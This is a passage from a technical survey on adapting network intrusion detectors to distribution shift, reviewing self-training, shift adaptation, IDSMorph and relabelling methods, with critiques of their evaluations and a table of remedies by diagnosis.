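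Alignment can also fail when the share of attacks changes. Suppose attacks make up half of the source flows and 1% of the target flows, and the transformation makes the two overall distributions identical. Any detector then flags the same share of flows in both. A detector that is perfect on the source therefore flags half of the target flows, and at least 98% of those alarms are false.

### Self-training on unlabelled traffic

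In self-training, a classifier labels target flows, and the operator adds those with the most confident pseudo-labels to the training data and retrains the classifier. In *Detecting and Mitigating Sampling Bias in Cybersecurity with Unlabeled Data*, Thirumuruganathan, Deniz and colleagues (2024) combine two self-training methods with two tests for whether a correction is necessary. They use "sampling bias" to mean any difference between training and deployment data.

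One test trains a logistic regression to distinguish source records from target records and reports bias if its held-out accuracy is at least 60%. The other trains a network to place source records of the same class close together. It then compares the typical distance from a target record to its k-th nearest source record with the typical distance from a source record to its k-th nearest source record.

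Thirumuruganathan and colleagues evaluated the tests on 10,000 variants of each of four pairs of malware datasets. They counted a variant as biased if a classifier trained on labelled target data had an F-score at least five points higher than one trained on source data. Both tests identified biased variants with an F-score of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for a permutation test. However, they used the source-versus-target classifier to construct some of the variants, which probably favours the test based on it. They do not report results for either test on intrusion data.

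Both corrections learn a new representation of the records to produce better pseudo-labels. The contrastive method averages the source attacks and the benign source records separately to get a typical example of each class, and gives each target record the label of the closer example. It then adjusts the representation so that records with the same label move together and records with different labels move apart, and repeats the process.

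The cycle method trains a classifier on the source and uses it to label the target. It then trains a second classifier on those pseudo-labels, checks its predictions against the true source labels, and uses the errors to update the representation. This check cannot detect mistakes on traffic that the source lacks. If the method labels a new attack benign, the second classifier learns the mistake, and the check misses it because the source has no examples of that attack.

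The table gives the gains in points of F-score. The gap is how much better a classifier does when trained on labelled target records than when trained on source records. DANN is an alignment method that trains a network until a second network cannot distinguish source records from target records.

| Training and test data | Gap | Contrastive | Cycle | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, Transcendent to AndroZoo | 16.9 | 12.3 | 14.3 | 9.8 |
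| Android apps, AndroZoo to Transcendent | 12.9 | 10.2 | 10.6 | 8.1 |
| Windows programs, Ember to UCSB | 26.1 | 19.1 | 21.3 | 14.7 |
| Windows programs, Ember to BODMAS | 27.3 | 22.3 | 22.7 | 16.1 |
| CIC-IDS2017, first three days to Friday | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.8 | not reported |
| CIC-IDS2017 to BoT-IoT | 12.4 | 9.1 | 10.2 | not reported |
| CIC-IDS2017 to ToN-IoT | 14.6 | 11.4 | 12.3 | not reported |

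Thirumuruganathan and colleagues summarise the gains as up to 10 to 16 points when the bias is large, although their gains on Windows are larger. When they included test records that resembled neither the training data nor the unlabelled data, the cycle method closed only 12.4 points of a 22.7-point gap.

The intrusion results are harder to interpret because the unlabelled data in all three tests came from Thursday of CIC-IDS2017, even when the test data came from a different network. As the paper defines it, the gap then compares a classifier trained on Thursday with one trained on the first three days, and both could perform poorly on the test data. A gap of 4.2 points on Friday might mean only that both classifiers miss most of the same attacks. The paper gives no absolute F-scores for these tests that would show whether they do.

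Thirumuruganathan and colleagues reject importance weighting because its benefit "drops off steeply" as the two kinds of data diverge. They did not run it as a baseline, so their study doesn't show that self-training beats it.

*Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* describes a system that also uses pseudo-labels, and updates the detector only after finding a shift. Its network learns to place normal flows close together, and the system labels each new flow by its similarity to the average normal flow. After a shift, the system selects a small set of old and new flows and trains a copy of the network on them. A penalty keeps the similarities between flows close to those in the old network, so that the copy retains what the network learned from earlier traffic.

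This system needs labels for its initial training but none afterwards. The paper reports F1 scores up to 11.7% higher than those of OWAD, which needs clean normal traffic to adapt, and up to 7.4% higher than those of SSF, which keeps a memory of representative flows.

One of its two main tests is weak evidence. The researchers trained the network on CIC-IDS2017 and adapted it to a 2019 dataset. Because over 99% of that dataset is attacks, they added synthetic benign flows until these made up 98% of the benign class. They appear to have done this before dividing the data into adaptation and test sets, which would leave interpolated copies of the same few flows in both. Their features also included addresses and timestamps, which Roy and Minu recommend removing. The other test, on traffic collected at Kyoto University between 2007 and 2014, covers a much longer period.

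### Learning normal behaviour on the target network

Another option is to learn what is normal from the target itself instead of relying on source labels. *IDSMorph* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) first trains two neural networks on 8.1 million unlabelled flows from an internet backbone. These convert each flow's packet sizes, timing and directions, along with the relations between clients and services, into a list of numbers, and they stay fixed after deployment.

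On the target network, IDSMorph groups flows by the service they use and clusters the flows in each group. It treats the centre of the largest cluster as normal and measures how far each flow is from it. It makes similar comparisons across related services, among the clients of one service, and among clients across all services. If any of the four distances is too large, it raises an alarm. It updates the centres in each time window, using past values to smooth out brief changes.

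In their summary, Fu and colleagues report that moving to another dataset lowered IDSMorph's F1 by at most 0.12 points, but their detailed results show drops of up to 1 point. The 16 other detectors lost 55 points on average, and still lost more than 34 after fine-tuning on 5% of the target data. The study did not include importance weighting among the methods it compared.

IDSMorph had a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.9999 in a month on a research organisation's network, with attacks staged at times unknown to the defenders. Attacks made up less than 0.0005% of 2.27 billion records, or at most about 11,000, so that precision implies roughly one false alarm in the month. That is remarkably few for a detector that flags anything unusual. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a log of staged attacks does not prove that all other traffic was benign.

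IDSMorph depends on benign flows dominating each group. If a flood makes up most of a service's traffic and most of the related traffic used for comparison, IDSMorph will learn the flood as normal. It also needs enough similar traffic before it can evaluate a flow, so coverage is poor at first and for rarely used services.

### Relabelling after concept shift

When p(y|x) has changed, some of the source labels are wrong for the target. Pseudo-labels make this worse because they come from the outdated rule. In the earlier example, where administrators' bursts of short logins look like password guessing, a classifier trained on the old data would label the bursts as attacks, and retraining it on those labels would reinforce the error.

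The operator therefore needs new labels from the affected traffic, and must also reduce the influence of the old ones. Suppose the source contains 1,000 such bursts labelled as attacks, and an analyst labels 50 new ones as benign. If the two sets are pooled, 95% of the bursts are still labelled as attacks, and the detector will keep flagging them. The operator can delete the old bursts or give each new one more than 20 times the weight of an old one. NetGuard adds new labels to the old set, so it could have this problem.

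It is safer to remove only the source flows that resemble those whose labels changed than to discard all the old data. Discarding everything would also remove the examples the detector needs to recognise attacks that have not occurred recently. If administrators and attackers now produce identical flows, relabelling cannot separate them, and the operator needs another feature, such as whether the login came from an administrator's machine.

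Full retraining scores best in Gupta and colleagues' overall results, at 93% to 99% for the neural network. Those scores may be too high if the 70/30 split put near-copies of the same flows in both the training and test sets. Few operators could label 70% of their traffic to retrain this way.

### Remedies by diagnosis

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Data needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks changed | Prior correction | Estimate of the target's attack share | Small errors in the false-alarm rate distort the estimate |
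| Scores drifted but the ranking survived | New threshold | Labelled target attacks, or a limit on alarms | Higher recall brings too many false alarms |
| Target traffic missing from the source | Selective labelling and retraining | Labels for unfamiliar target flows | The selected flows contain few attacks |
| Attacks look different | Stable features or alignment | Unlabelled target traffic | Alignment matches new attacks to benign flows |
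| Moderate change, no target labels | Self-training | Unlabelled target traffic and source labels | The classifier reinforces its own mistakes |
| Benign traffic differs widely between networks | Boundaries learned on the target | Mostly benign target traffic | Sustained attacks become the norm |
| Same features, different labels | Relabelling and retraining | New labels and removal of outdated ones | Old labels outvote new ones, or the detector forgets old attacks |
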